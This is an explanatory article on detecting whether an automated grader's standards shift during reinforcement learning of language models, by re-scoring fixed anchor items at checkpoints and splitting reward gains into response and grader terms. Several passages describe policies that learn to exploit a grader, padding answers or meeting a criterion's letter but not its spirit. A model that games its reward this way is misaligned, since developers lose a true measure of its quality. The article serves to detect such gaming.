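# Testing whether an automated grader's standards change during reinforcement learning by re-scoring fixed examples at checkpoints

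## Why a rising reward does not show which model changed

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its outputs and making high-scoring outputs more likely. For some tasks a simple program can supply the score, for instance by checking a sum against an answer key. No such program exists for most of what people ask of a language model, such as a summary or advice, so developers use a second model to score the outputs. If that second model also changes during training, scores from before and after the change are not comparable. Developers can check for such a change by having each version of the scoring model score the same fixed set of examples and comparing the results.

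The training loop is short. The language model in training, known as the policy, answers a batch of prompts. A grader, meaning any automated system that scores the policy's responses, gives each answer a number. An optimisation algorithm adjusts the policy's weights so that answers with above-average scores become more probable, and the next batch begins. At intervals the training software saves a copy of the policy, called a checkpoint, and it can save copies of the grader in the same way. The figure that people watch during a run is the mean reward, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes as the plain average of the scores in a batch. (Many systems also subtract a penalty when the policy moves far from its starting point. Mean reward here means the grader's scores alone.)

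Lambert introduces the method with a thermostat that earns one point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. The rule for awarding points never changes, so if the thermostat starts to earn more, either its behaviour or the weather must have changed. Language-model training replaces that rule with a learned model, which the developers can alter, so a rising score could come from a change in either the model being trained or the model that scores it.

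One common kind of grader is a reward model, a network that developers train, usually on human preferences between pairs of responses, to give a response a numerical score. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) sets out the standard recipe, in which the probability that a person prefers response y to response y′ on prompt x is σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where r is the reward model's score and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 0.1 to every score doesn't change how well the model fits the human preferences. A retrained reward model can therefore rank responses the same way as before but give them a higher average score.

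An LLM judge is a language model that developers prompt to score or compare responses. The prompt often contains a rubric, which is a written list of requirements, or criteria, for a response. A rubric for a question about painkillers might have one criterion on stating the maximum daily dose and another on warning about alcohol. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) expresses the resulting reward as a weighted sum of the criterion scores.

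### Splitting the change in mean reward

The grader at step t gives response y on prompt x the score sₜ(x, y). Here, the grader includes everything that affects the score: its weights, prompt, rubric, and rule for combining criteria. The policy at step t is πₜ, and M(s, π) is the mean score that grader s gives to policy π's responses over a fixed pool of prompts.

At the start of the run the log records M(s₀, π₀). At step t it records M(sₜ, πₜ). Both models may have changed in between, and the log has no entry in which only one of them did. The missing quantity is M(s₀, πₜ), the mean score of the old grader on the new responses. Adding it and subtracting it again gives

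M(sₜ, πₜ) − M(s₀, π₀) = [M(s₀, πₜ) − M(s₀, π₀)] + [M(sₜ, πₜ) − M(s₀, πₜ)]

The left-hand bracket, the response term, compares two sets of responses under one grader, and the right-hand bracket, the grader term, compares two graders on one set of responses. The equation is an identity and assumes nothing about either model, but it requires the same pool of prompts at both steps. If a run moves to harder prompts halfway through, that adds another source of change.

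Suppose mean reward rises from 0.50 to 0.70, and the old grader gives the new responses a mean score of 0.58. The response term is 0.58 − 0.50 = 0.08, and the grader term is 0.70 − 0.58 = 0.12, so more than half of the increase comes from the grader scoring the same text higher.

| | Responses from π₀ | Responses from πₜ |
|---|---|---|
| Old grader s₀ | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| New grader sₜ | 0.55 | 0.70 |

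The training log contains only 0.50 and 0.70. The remaining cell, the new grader's score for the old responses, is an invented 0.55, chosen to show that the split depends on which change is made first. Changing the grader first and the policy second attributes 0.05 of the rise to the grader and 0.15 to the responses. The order matters here because the grader's scores rose more for the new responses than for the old ones. The equation changes the policy first because developers usually want to know how well the current responses would have scored under the original grader.

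A frozen grader keeps the same weights, prompt and rubric throughout the run, so sₜ equals s₀ and the grader term is zero apart from random variation in scoring. Some training methods deliberately change the grader during the run. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes refining the reward model with the updated language model and fresh human feedback, which makes it a co-adapted grader.

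### What the response term contains

A response term of 0.08 shows that responses improved only if the old grader scored the new responses accurately. Chaudhari and colleagues distinguish a policy's mean under a hypothetical "oracular" reward, which captures exactly what people want, from its mean under the estimated reward. Developers want the oracular mean to rise, but they can verify only that the estimated mean has risen. Chaudhari and colleagues point out that this may be uninformative wherever the reward model is inaccurate.

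The response term is an estimated gain of this kind, with s₀ as the estimate. Suppose careful human raters would give the old responses 0.48 on average and the new ones 0.51, a real improvement of 0.03. The old grader, s₀, scores the old responses 0.02 too high and the new ones 0.07 too high, so growth in its error accounts for the other 0.05 of the estimated gain. The policy has, in effect, found kinds of answer that s₀ overrates. Further scoring with s₀ cannot separate the 0.03 from the 0.05, because s₀ makes the same error each time.

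Labels from outside the grader can show whether the grader or the model it scores has changed. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls for held-out human judgments, among other checks, before anyone trusts a high score. It draws on work by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who found that optimising hard against an imperfect reward model can eventually lower performance under a stronger, "gold-standard" one. In simulations, a gold-standard model can also replace human judges when the grader changes between rounds, as in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025).

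*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) gives an example from training on mathematics problems, where the judge that supplied the reward never saw the reference answers. The researchers also marked 256 of the policy's training samples per step against an answer key, over 100 steps. Accuracy rose together in the three runs with an informative reward, while a run with random rewards was 2 to 5 percentage points lower from step 20 onward. This is decent evidence of real improvement, because the answer key is unaffected by the judge's mistakes. With the judge's reward, the policy solved 31 problems from the MATH500 benchmark that the base model had missed in four attempts, but no longer solved 15 that the base model had solved. With random rewards, it gained 25 and lost 22, so counting only newly solved problems would have made even a random reward look effective.

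Mathematics is an easy case because the outside labels can come from an answer key. Advice rarely has an answer key, so its labels have to come from human raters.

### When anchor items can estimate the grader term

Computing the grader term exactly requires running the old grader on today's responses. A team can do this if it saved its old reward model or pinned its judge to downloadable weights. Often, though, the old grader is gone because a provider has retired the model or changed it without notice. The team then has only a record of the scores the old grader gave to particular items.

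An anchor item is a fixed prompt with one or more fixed responses that developers keep to re-score later, and an anchor set is a collection of these items. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) uses an anchor set to monitor judges of deployed products, where, as in training, a change in the average score may come from either the product or the judge. Li draws the items before monitoring starts, attaches human labels that never change, and has the current judge re-score one item at regular intervals. Because the anchor responses are fixed, only a change in the judge can shift their expected score. The same argument applies to training, with the policy in place of the product.

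A change in the anchors' scores shows that the grader changed, but not how much of the reward gain that change explains. Let δ(x, y) = sₜ(x, y) − s₀(x, y) be the grader's shift on a single item. The grader term is the average of δ over the policy's new responses, while re-scoring gives the average of δ over the anchors. These averages match if the grader moved every score by the same amount, or if the anchors resemble the new responses in whatever respects the shift depends on. Otherwise they can differ. In the table above, anchors that resembled the policy's early responses would show a shift of 0.05. A developer who subtracted that from the gain of 0.20 would attribute 0.15 to the change in responses, almost twice the true response term.

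Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, measured the mismatch directly, again outside training. They had older and newer versions of several judges score 48 anchors and a larger pool of other machine-learning research proposals.

| Judge replacement | Shift on anchors | Shift on other proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter (interval includes zero) |
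| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | 0.45 stricter | 0.73 stricter |

The shifts are in standard deviations of the scores, so small differences between the columns mean little. The anchor estimate was correct for Qwen, nearly three times the actual shift for Gemma, and more than a third too low for the GPT pair.

In the Gemma result, the direction of the change depended on the quality of the proposal. When Zhang and Yang divided the pool by human reviewers' overall scores, the newer judge was 0.80 standard deviations stricter than the older one on the weakest third and 0.43 more lenient on the strongest third. If a grader changed this way while a policy improved from weak answers to strong ones, anchors saved on the first day would show it becoming stricter, even as its leniency toward the later answers inflated mean reward. The estimate of the grader term would then have the wrong sign. How often this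 happens in training is unknown; the proposals came from conference submissions, and no policy was learning from the scores.

### Three events that share the name "drift"

Writers on automated grading use "drift" for at least three different events, and only one of them is what re-scoring anchors tests directly.

**The scoring function changes.** The grader gives the same prompt and response a different score under the same stated criterion because the model behind it has changed. This is grader drift in the strict sense. In Li's data, replacing one Gemini model with another as judge of about 1,500 assistant responses raised mean scores by 0.02 to 0.07 on a 0-to-1 scale for four of the five qualities judged, while the mean score for correctness barely changed.

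Some training methods rewrite the text of their rubric as the policy improves. EvoLM, a system cited by Shan and Shao, replaced a criterion such as "Ensure mathematical accuracy" with one that named the answer, 144, and how to derive it. They cite this as evidence of "semantic drift", which they define as a shift in what a criterion means even when its wording stays the same, but the example fits that definition poorly because the wording changed.

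Changing the judge's prompt can shift anchor scores, just as changing the model can. When Li kept the same judge model but gave it a stricter scoring prompt, including an instruction to reserve the top mark for flawless work, scores on four of the same five qualities fell by 0.04 to 0.15. A shift in anchor scores therefore doesn't show whether the model or its prompt changed. Re-scoring the anchors with the old prompt isolates the model's effect, and comparing the saved prompts will reveal any edit without an experiment.

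**An unchanged grader can misjudge new responses.** Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, define "judge drift" as a fixed judge's loss of agreement with the intended human evaluation when the stream of cases changes. They study chatbot judges in deployment, and one of their remedies is to change the rubric text, using a language model to write new candidate rubrics. Shan and Shao include two forms of this problem among their causes of semantic drift: responses that differ from those the grader scored earlier, and a policy that satisfies the letter of a criterion while violating its spirit. In the equation, the problem is in the response term. Anchor scores need not change, because the grader is the same.

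*When Rubrics Fail* (2026) reports a training run on virtual try-on, the task of generating a picture of a person in a chosen garment. The judge failed 11% of rubric items in the first five steps, 3% around step 40, when reward peaked, and 19% by the end. The paper says the same judge gave different verdicts on outputs of similar quality, and concludes that the reward was non-stationary. That conclusion depends on the quality being similar, because the policy produced different pictures at each point, and the fail rate, like mean reward, depends on both the pictures and the scoring function. Having the judge re-score the pictures from the first five steps at the end of the run, with the same rubric items, would test the scoring function on its own. A fail rate close to 11% would suggest that the change came from the pictures, or from the judge's errors on the later ones.

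## How a grader comes to change during training

Sometimes a grader changes because of an event outside the training run, such as a provider replacing a hosted judge. In other cases the training method itself changes the grader, usually by design. A common reason, given in *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026), is that a fixed grader can only push the policy towards preferences the grader already has, so progress stops once the grader can no longer tell the policy's responses apart.

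Developers have tried retraining the reward model between rounds, using one model to both answer and judge, training a separate judge alongside the policy, and training a model to rewrite the rubrics. These methods update different parts of the grader, so the re-scoring test has to hold different things fixed for each.

### Retraining the reward model between rounds

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early example from the AI company Anthropic. Crowdworkers talked with the current assistant and saw two possible responses at each turn. They chose the better response on helpfulness tasks and the more harmful one on "red-teaming" tasks, where they tried to provoke harmful output. The researchers trained reward models on these choices, trained new policies on the reward models' scores, and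 then gave the new policies to the crowdworkers to collect more comparisons. They repeated this roughly every week.

The comparisons therefore came from different models as the project went on. Bai and colleagues collected one batch from their initial models and another using rejection sampling, which generates several responses and keeps those that an early reward model scores highest. The last batch came from the policies in the weekly loop and contained more high-quality responses. A reward model retrained on such data is trained on more comparisons between two good answers. It may then give a lower score to an average answer that had compared well with the first models' output.

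The mix of tasks a grader is trained on also affects its standards. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained mainly on helpfulness did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and those trained mainly on harmlessness did much worse than chance at judging helpfulness. Training on both kinds of data solved this, and larger reward models were less sensitive to the proportions. With a small reward model, though, if crowdworkers happened to do more red-teaming one week, cautious answers could score higher without anyone intending it.

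Even two reward models trained on data from the same source can disagree. Bai and colleagues split a dataset in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained a policy with one of them. Up to about 150,000 training samples, the two reward models gave the policy's responses similar mean scores. After that, the reward model used to train the policy gave higher scores than the other, which suggests that the policy had found responses that this model overrated. Replacing it with the other reward model at that point would have lowered the mean reward without any change in the policy.

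To test for this kind of change, a team saves the reward model from every round and has each version score the anchor set. The text template around each conversation and any rescaling of the scores must stay the same. The anchors should also stay out of the new comparisons, because training on them could move their scores in ways that don't carry over to other responses. If the scores shift, the team can retrain the reward model on the old comparisons with a different random seed, as a control to help find the cause. A shift of similar size in the control would mean that retraining can produce it without the new data.

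### One model that both answers and judges

In the self-rewarding method, which Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2024, the model being trained also scores its own responses. It writes several responses to a prompt and scores each one. Training then makes the model more likely to write the highest-scoring response than the lowest-scoring one. The updated model both writes and scores the responses in the next round.

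Li, Xin and colleagues (2026) point out in *EVOLM* that the judging prompt in this method never changes. The grader can still change, because every policy update changes the weights that process the prompt. Any change in how the model judges is a side effect of training it to answer. Meta-rewarding, a later method, also trains the model's judging, using a "meta-judge" that rates the model's own judgments.

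Chu and colleagues warn that a judge's own labels can reinforce its biases. Suppose the model slightly favours answers that begin by praising the question. Those answers become the chosen ones, and the policy writes more of them. The same update could also make the model give more credit for praise when it acts as a judge. Mean reward would then rise for both reasons.

CREAM (consistency-regularised self-rewarding) tries to limit the damage from unreliable labels. It has successive versions of the model rank the same responses, and relies less on the resulting preference labels when the rankings disagree. This is close to re-scoring an anchor set, except that the responses are new in each round. Agreement could therefore fall because the judge changed more than before, or because the new responses were harder to rank.

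The test is easy to run with a true anchor set. The team loads each saved checkpoint as the judge and has it score the same responses, keeping the judging prompt and sampling settings unchanged. The judge and the policy are one model, so the team can't freeze the policy while the judge changes, but an old checkpoint can still score new responses. This gives M(s₀, πₜ), which is missing from the training log, and only requires storing one extra copy of the weights.

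### A separate judge trained alongside the policy

In J-Zero, Chu and colleagues use three models. The Solver is the policy, and it answers tasks that a second language model, the Challenger, writes. The Judge is a reward model with 8 billion parameters that was trained on human preference data before the run.

Each iteration has three stages. The Challenger trains for 5 steps and gets more reward for tasks on which the Solver scores badly. The Solver then trains for 15 steps on the Judge's scores. Finally, the Judge trains for 8 steps on pairs of responses from the other two models. The Judge stays fixed during the first two stages, so all rewards within an iteration come from the same version of the Judge, and rewards in different iterations come from different versions.

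The Judge's training pairs carry no human labels and none from the Judge. Chu and colleagues label each pair according to how the two responses came about:

- In a role-asymmetry pair, the Solver and the Challenger answer the same task, and the Solver's answer counts as better. The Solver has trained to answer such tasks, whereas the Challenger has trained only to make them difficult.
- In a subtask-amplification pair, the Challenger splits a task into three to five smaller ones, the Solver answers each, and the Challenger combines the results. The combined answer counts as better than the Solver's answer to the whole task in one attempt.

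The update then applies the preference formula from the standard recipe, known as the Bradley–Terry model. If J(x, y) is the Judge's raw score, y⁺ the response labelled better and y⁻ the other, training minimises the average of

−log σ(J(x, y⁺) − J(x, y⁻))

Suppose the Judge gives the better response a raw score of 2.0 and the worse one 1.5. The difference is 0.5, so the Judge assigns a probability of 0.62 to the label and the loss is 0.47. Raising both scores by 1 leaves the loss unchanged, but the Solver's reward for the better response, σ(J(x, y)), rises from 0.88 to 0.95. A uniform rise would largely cancel out in the policy update, which compares each response with others to the same task, but it would still increase the mean reward in the log.

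Chu and colleagues checked the labels by asking an outside LLM judge, Claude Opus 4.8, which response in each pair was better. It agreed with 87.9% of the role-asymmetry labels at first and about 66% later, a decline they attribute to harder tasks that both models struggle with. For the amplification pairs, agreement was only 21.1% in the first iteration, passed 50% in the fourth, and later reached 70 to 80%. The two kinds of pair made up equal shares of the training data, so overall agreement in the first iteration was about 55%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Chu and colleagues correctly argue that the Judge always had one usable source of labels, but the loss gave the unreliable source the same weight.

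#### What a fixed test found

After every iteration, Chu and colleagues also ran the Judge on RM-Bench, a fixed benchmark of response pairs in which one response is known to be better. This is a form of anchor re-scoring from an actual training run. The Judge's average accuracy rose from 92.61% to 93.95%.

| RM-Bench pairs | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Chat | +3.70 |
| Math | +1.24 |
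| Code | +0.34 |
| Safety | +0.10 |
| Hard (better response has the plainer style) | +4.77 |
| Normal | +0.01 |
| Easy (better response has the more elaborate style) | −0.74 |

The first four rows divide the benchmark by subject and the last three by difficulty. The split by difficulty is more informative about what changed. Accuracy rose where the worse response had an elaborate style and fell slightly where the better one did, a pattern the average alone would not show. We would expect this pattern if the Judge had started giving less credit for style.

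Accuracy can stay the same while many verdicts change. Suppose a reward model picks the better response in 930 of 1,000 pairs, and after retraining it gets 40 of those wrong and 40 of the others right. Accuracy is still 93.0%, but 80 verdicts have changed. If each RM-Bench pair counts equally, the rise from 92.61% to 93.95% could reflect changes in anywhere from 1.3% to 13.4% of the verdicts. Finding the actual number requires comparing the verdicts pair by pair. Accuracy on pairs also doesn't measure severity, meaning how low or high a grader scores overall.

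To test whether the changes in the Judge affected the policy, Chu and colleagues repeated the run with a frozen Judge. They made the same comparison with a smaller Judge of 3 billion parameters.

| Judge | Benchmarks with checkable answers | Open-ended benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, frozen | 52.72 | 16.37 |
| 8 billion parameters, retrained | 54.38 | 20.81 |
| 3 billion parameters, frozen | 52.06 | 19.58 |
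| 3 billion parameters, retrained | 52.62 | 22.33 |

Retraining the Judge helped in all four comparisons, and most on the open-ended benchmarks, where language models from outside the training loop did the scoring. With the larger Judge, the frozen run matched the retrained one for three iterations and then levelled off. Chu and colleagues conclude that the Solver had reached the limit of what the frozen Judge could distinguish. The timing also fits a simpler explanation, and both could be true. In the fourth iteration, most of the amplification labels became correct and the retrained Judge began to learn from better data.

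In J-Zero, the tasks also become harder as the Challenger trains, so mean reward can fall even if the Solver has improved and the Judge hasn't changed. Scoring the same old tasks and answers with each saved version of the Judge ensures that changes in the Challenger and Solver don't affect the comparison.

### Rubrics rewritten by a trained generator

EvoLM keeps the judge frozen and changes the rubric. Li and colleagues use one model, Qwen3-8B, as both the policy and the rubric generator, which writes a new rubric for each prompt. The judge, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, scores responses against that rubric. Training alternates between 50 steps for the policy and 50 for the generator.

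The generator earns reward for rubrics that help the judge to tell a better response from a worse one. For a rubric r, that reward is

0.7 × [J(r, a⁺) − J(r, a⁻)] + 0.3 × F(r)

where J is now the judge's score under the rubric, a⁺ and a⁻ are the better and worse responses, and F is 1 if the rubric has a valid format and 0 if not. Suppose the judge, using a valid rubric, gives 0.9 to the better response and 0.5 to the worse. The generator's reward is 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.58.

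Li and colleagues obtain such pairs without human labels in several ways. Their main method, "temporal contrast", pairs a response from the current policy with one from 20 to 100 steps earlier and treats the current one as better. This works if the policy is improving. If the policy has started to pad its answers instead, the generator earns reward for criteria that favour padding. Shan and Shao warn of such feedback loops in methods that update rubrics and policy together.

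Temporal contrast also affects how to interpret anchor scores. An anchor response from an early checkpoint resembles the "worse" response in these pairs, so training pushes the generator towards rubrics that score the anchor below current responses. Because the method is designed to widen this gap in scores, a widening gap is not independent evidence that the policy has improved.

In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a user asks for help understanding a constant sense of dread. At step 100, the rubric gave a weight of 0.40 to explaining the nature of dread and 0.10 to insights into causes or coping strategies. By step 1,000, its largest weight, 0.60, was on practical coping strategies. Li and colleagues describe this as a change from generic criteria to detailed ones, but it also changed what the rubric rewards. A clear explanation with no coping advice would probably score lower at the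 end of the run than at the start, even though the judge's parameters were the same.

#### What the published figures compare

Li and colleagues counted the rubrics' "label-only" criteria, meaning those of 40 characters or fewer, such as "Keyword Frequency". The judge has to work out what to check from such a short label. Over 100 prompts, these made up 21.9% of all criteria for Qwen3-8B before any training, 23.5% at step 100 and 0.3% at step 1,000.

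*Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports similar statistics for a related method, RACE, and for its own run of EvoLM.

| Source | Label-only criteria | What the figures compare |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 21.9% and 0.3% | Untrained model and EvoLM at step 1,000 |
| Li and colleagues | 23.5% and 0.3% | EvoLM at steps 100 and 1,000 |
| Chen and colleagues | 20.9% and 9.9% | RACE at steps 50 and 700 |
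| Chen and colleagues | 11.8% and 9.9% | EvoLM at step 1,000 and RACE at step 700 |

The two papers give very different values for EvoLM at step 1,000. Its rubrics averaged 3.0 criteria of 112 characters each in Li and colleagues' run, and 5.2 criteria of about 60 characters each in Chen and colleagues' run. The two runs evidently produced different kinds of rubric, so comparing RACE's 9.9% with the original 0.3% doesn't establish that RACE's rubrics are vaguer. All these figures measure changes in the rubrics' wording, but not how much any response's score changed.

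Rubrics can also deteriorate without anyone intending it. In a version of EvoLM with no reward for valid format or for the size of the score gap, the share of valid rubrics fell from over 85% to 23% by step 1,000. This decline was not visible in the policy's benchmark results, which averaged 69.5% across twelve benchmarks, compared with 69.3% for the full method, whose rubrics were 99% valid.

#### Rewriting rubrics only when scores bunch together

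RACE keeps EvoLM's basic design but changes the timing of the generator's training. The policy writes a group of eight responses to each prompt and learns from the differences between their scores, so it learns nothing when all eight score the same. Chen and colleagues found that this happened in 24.5% of groups. In 95.5% of those groups, every response scored at least 0.8, so the usual problem was a rubric that all eight responses already satisfied.

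When scores are nearly equal but the texts differ, RACE treats the rubric as the likely cause. It stores the highest- and lowest-scoring responses along with the gap between their scores. Later, the generator writes new candidate rubrics for the prompt, and the frozen judge scores the stored pair under each one. A candidate's reward is its new gap divided by the old gap (or by 0.05 if the old gap is smaller than that), clipped to between −1 and 1.

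Suppose the stored responses scored 0.84 and 0.80, a gap of 0.04. Under one new rubric they score 0.70 and 0.55. Dividing the new gap of 0.15 by 0.05 gives 3, which the limit reduces to 1. Under another they score 0.60 and 0.63, which reverses the order and gives −0.6. The method thus rewards a new rubric for widening a gap that was small under the old one, and if the old order was wrong, the new rubric amplifies the mistake. The first new rubric also lowered both scores, but the reward doesn't measure that change in severity.

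RACE already performs much of an anchor test, since it re-scores stored responses with the same judge and a new rubric. But it stores only 2,048 pairs and discards the oldest as new ones arrive. A team could copy some early pairs into a permanent anchor set and track the gap and the average score over the whole run.

RACE and the main version of EvoLM use the same weights for the policy and the generator. A policy update can therefore change the rubrics, unless the software keeps a separate copy of the generator. Li and colleagues also tried separate models for the two roles, and the policy's average was again 69.3%, although this doubled the memory needed. Separate models make it easier to tell which update changed the rubrics.

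### Separating the rubric from the judge

When both the rubric and the judge may have changed, scoring the anchors at the start and the end gives only the combined effect. To separate the two, a team needs four sets of scores. Let A(r, j) be the mean anchor score under rubrics r and judge j, with 0 for old and 1 for new. The total change splits in the same way as the change in mean reward:

A(r₁, j₁) − A(r₀, j₀) = [A(r₁, j₀) − A(r₀, j₀)] + [A(r₁, j₁) − A(r₁, j₀)]

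The left-hand bracket is the effect of the new rubrics under the old judge, and the right-hand bracket is the effect of the new judge under the new rubrics. The order of the changes can matter here too, which can be checked using the remaining combination, A(r₀, j₁).

Li and colleagues ran this kind of comparison after training, using accuracy on RewardBench 2, another fixed benchmark for graders, instead of mean anchor scores. They combined rubrics from the untrained and the trained generator with several judges.

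| Judge | Untrained generator's rubrics | Trained generator's rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B (used in training) | 26.2% | 46.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 39.7% | 62.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 30.1% | 28.7% |

The trained rubrics added 19.8 points with the smaller Qwen judge and 22.7 with the larger one. Moving to the larger judge added 13.5 points with the untrained rubrics and 16.4 with the trained ones. Each change adds about the same amount whichever is made first, so the split between them is fairly clear.

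With Mistral-7B, the order in which the changes are made matters a great deal. Suppose a team had started with the untrained rubrics and Qwen3-1.7B, and ended with the trained rubrics and Mistral-7B. Accuracy would have risen only from 26.2% to 28.7%. If the rubrics change first, they add 19.8 points and the new judge then removes 17.3. If the judge changes first, it adds 3.9 points and the new rubrics then remove 1.4. The trained rubrics helped the judge they had been trained with but did not help Mistral-7B on this benchmark, so there is no single "rubric effect" to report. The team should instead report accuracy for all four combinations of rubrics and judge.

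To run the test on anchors, a team has to save the text of the old rubric for each anchor prompt, because the old generator might write a different one if run again. The new generator then writes rubrics for the same prompts, preferably several for each, so that the result doesn't depend on one random draw. The judge's prompt, its sampling settings and the rule for combining criteria stay the same throughout. In EvoLM and RACE the judge is frozen, so two sets of scores are enough, one with the old rubrics and one with the new. Rubric-ARM trains the rubric generator and the judge together, so it would need scores for all four combinations of old and new rubrics with old and new judges, and its developers would have to keep the old judge's weights.

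## How to build an anchor set and re-score it

The tests described so far, whether for a retrained reward model or a rewritten rubric, follow the same six steps:

1. Before training starts, choose the prompts and responses and fix their text.
2. Attach reference labels. A reference label is a score or preference that someone, usually a human rater, gives an item in advance and nobody changes afterwards.
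3. Score every item with the starting grader, several times if its scores vary between runs.
4. Store the items, labels, scores and raw outputs, along with everything needed to repeat the scoring.
5. Score every item again at checkpoints set in advance, and just before and after any planned change to the grader.
6. Subtract each item's first score from its new score, and look at the individual differences before averaging them.

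The first scoring has to happen right away, because the old grader may be gone by the time anyone suspects a problem. It also needs extra repeats, because any random error in it affects every later comparison.

Li works with deployed judges and re-scores one randomly drawn anchor after every fifth item in the stream. This suits a service whose provider might change it at any time. A training run produces a limited number of grader versions, so a team can score the whole anchor set with each one.

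In Li's comparison of two Gemini judges, the mean correctness score barely changed, but the judges gave identical scores to only 70% of the responses. Some of the other 30% might also have received different scores if the old judge had scored them twice, which is another reason to repeat the first scoring.

A team can detect a change in the grader's standards without reference labels, but accurate labels help show whether the grader moved towards or away from human judgment. The labels don't have to match the grader's scale exactly. Li records the average gap between the starting grader's scores and the human ratings, then looks for changes in that gap, so a constant difference between the two scales cancels out.

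### Choosing the responses

The items should cover a wide range of quality. Zhang and Yang used 12 sound research proposals, 12 with flaws that reviewers had identified, and 24 ordinary ones. When they drew just 8 of these at random, 62% of the draws gave them no way to compare sound proposals with flawed ones. When they kept the proportions fixed, 16 to 24 anchors gave the same diagnosis as all 48 at least 94% of the time, for two pairs of judges that were working normally. (The number a team needs depends on how small a change it wants to detect.)

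Anchors that vary in quality may still get similar scores. Gemma 3 scored all of Zhang and Yang's anchors between 6 and 8, even though the set included flawed proposals. The best-fitting line for converting these scores to Gemma 4's was 2.5 times the old score minus 11.67, which turns an old score of 4 into −1.7. Applying this conversion to other proposals increased the average gap between the judges from 0.06 to 0.74 standard deviations. A team should therefore check the starting grader's scores before finalizing the set, and add weaker or stronger items if the scores are too close together.

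Some items should be close to a decision boundary. For example, a criterion might require an answer about painkillers to state the maximum daily dose. A lenient grader would pass an answer that gives the dose per tablet and the maximum number of tablets, while a strict one would fail it. Both would fail an answer with no dose. Zhang and Yang treated a score of 6 as the boundary for accepting a proposal. Replacing GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5 changed the decision on 12.5% of the anchors but 33% of the other proposals. One possible reason is that half of the anchors were deliberately sound or flawed, and so less likely to be borderline. Borderline items can also exaggerate a change, so their results should be grouped separately.

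Each criterion needs its own passing and failing examples. Li's stricter prompt lowered scores for helpfulness by 0.15 but slightly raised those for verbosity, a difference that wouldn't show in a single overall score. Shan and Shao propose measuring drift separately for each criterion on a fixed set of responses, but note that nobody has yet validated the measure. One response can serve several criteria, as long as some responses in the set pass some criteria and fail others.

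Including several responses to the same prompt shows whether the grader still ranks them in the same order. Suppose three responses score 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 at the start of a run, and 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 later. The mean is still 0.6, but a policy that learns from score differences within the group would now learn to favor the response it would earlier have learned to avoid.

Known failures also belong in the set, such as padded answers, confident errors and responses that exploited a grader in an earlier run. Zhang and Yang took sound proposals and attached a list of defects written for a different proposal. Qwen 3.5 lowered its scores by 0.95 points on average, and Qwen 3.6 by only 0.30. Ordinary proposals alone could not have revealed that the newer judge was less easily misled.

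Finally, the set needs responses from both early and late policies, but late responses don't exist when training starts. An earlier run with a similar method can supply some. The team can also add current responses partway through training, as a separate group with its own starting date. If the team has saved the original grader, it can score the additions with that grader as well as the current one. The new items should never replace the old ones, because changing the contents of the set would change the average score.

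### Single responses and pairs

An anchor item can be a single response labeled with a reference score, or a pair of responses labeled to show which is better. Re-scoring single responses shows whether the grader has become harsher or more lenient, while re-scoring pairs shows whether it still ranks the better response higher. A reward model scores each response separately, so the same scores can be used for both checks.

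Some LLM judges read both responses in one prompt, and their choice can depend on which comes first. *RewardVerse* (2026), a study of graders for generated video, tested 48 pairs in both orders. Swapping the order reversed the verdict on 79% of pairs when the judge had no rubric and 56% when it had one, compared with about 50% for a judge choosing at random.

If a team always presents an anchor pair in the same order, a change in the judge's preference for the first position could look like a change in its standards. Scoring each pair in both orders distinguishes these changes but doubles the number of judge calls. The anchors should also follow the format used in training, since a judge might change how it compares pairs without changing how it scores single responses.

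### What has to stay the same

Only the part of the grader under test should change between scorings. Even the rubric's wording should stay the same unless it is what's being tested. Zhang and Yang found that Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of proposals the same score. When they reworded the prompt without changing its meaning, the standard deviation of its anchor scores rose from 0.31 to 0.53, while the older Mistral judge's fell only from 0.94 to 0.87. A team that reworded the prompt while replacing the judge would have underestimated how much the replacement narrowed the scores under the original wording.

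#### The RewardBench case

Software settings alone can change the results, as Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* describes. RewardBench includes a tool that measures how often a reward model scores the preferred response in a pair higher. Batch size, the number of texts the software processes at once, shouldn't affect the scores, but a user who ran the same model on the same data with batch sizes of 1, 2 and 3 got accuracies of 42.9%, 47.6% and 48.0%.

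The investigation found several problems, including that the software for the DeBERTa family of models mishandled batches. Five copies of the same text, processed together, received scores ranging from −1.98 to −2.74, while another model gave all five the same score. Scoring identical copies in one batch takes a few seconds and is worth doing with any reward model before building an anchor set.

The tokenizer, which splits text into the units a model reads, caused another problem. When it truncated long texts, it sometimes removed the end marker, where these reward models produce their score. The developers turned truncation off and moved the padding (filler that makes texts in a batch equally long) to the left. They then tested several models on 985 pairs.

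| Reward model and settings | Batch size 1 | Batch size 5 | Batch size 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A strong, correctly implemented model | 76.4% | 77.1% | 77.6% |
| An older OpenAssistant model | 59.0% | 59.9% | 60.0% |
| The user's model, correct chat template | 45.2% | 45.6% | 46.1% |
| The user's model, wrong chat template | 46.6% | 46.7% | 46.5% |
| The user's model, wrong template, before the fixes | 43.1% | 47.7% | not given |

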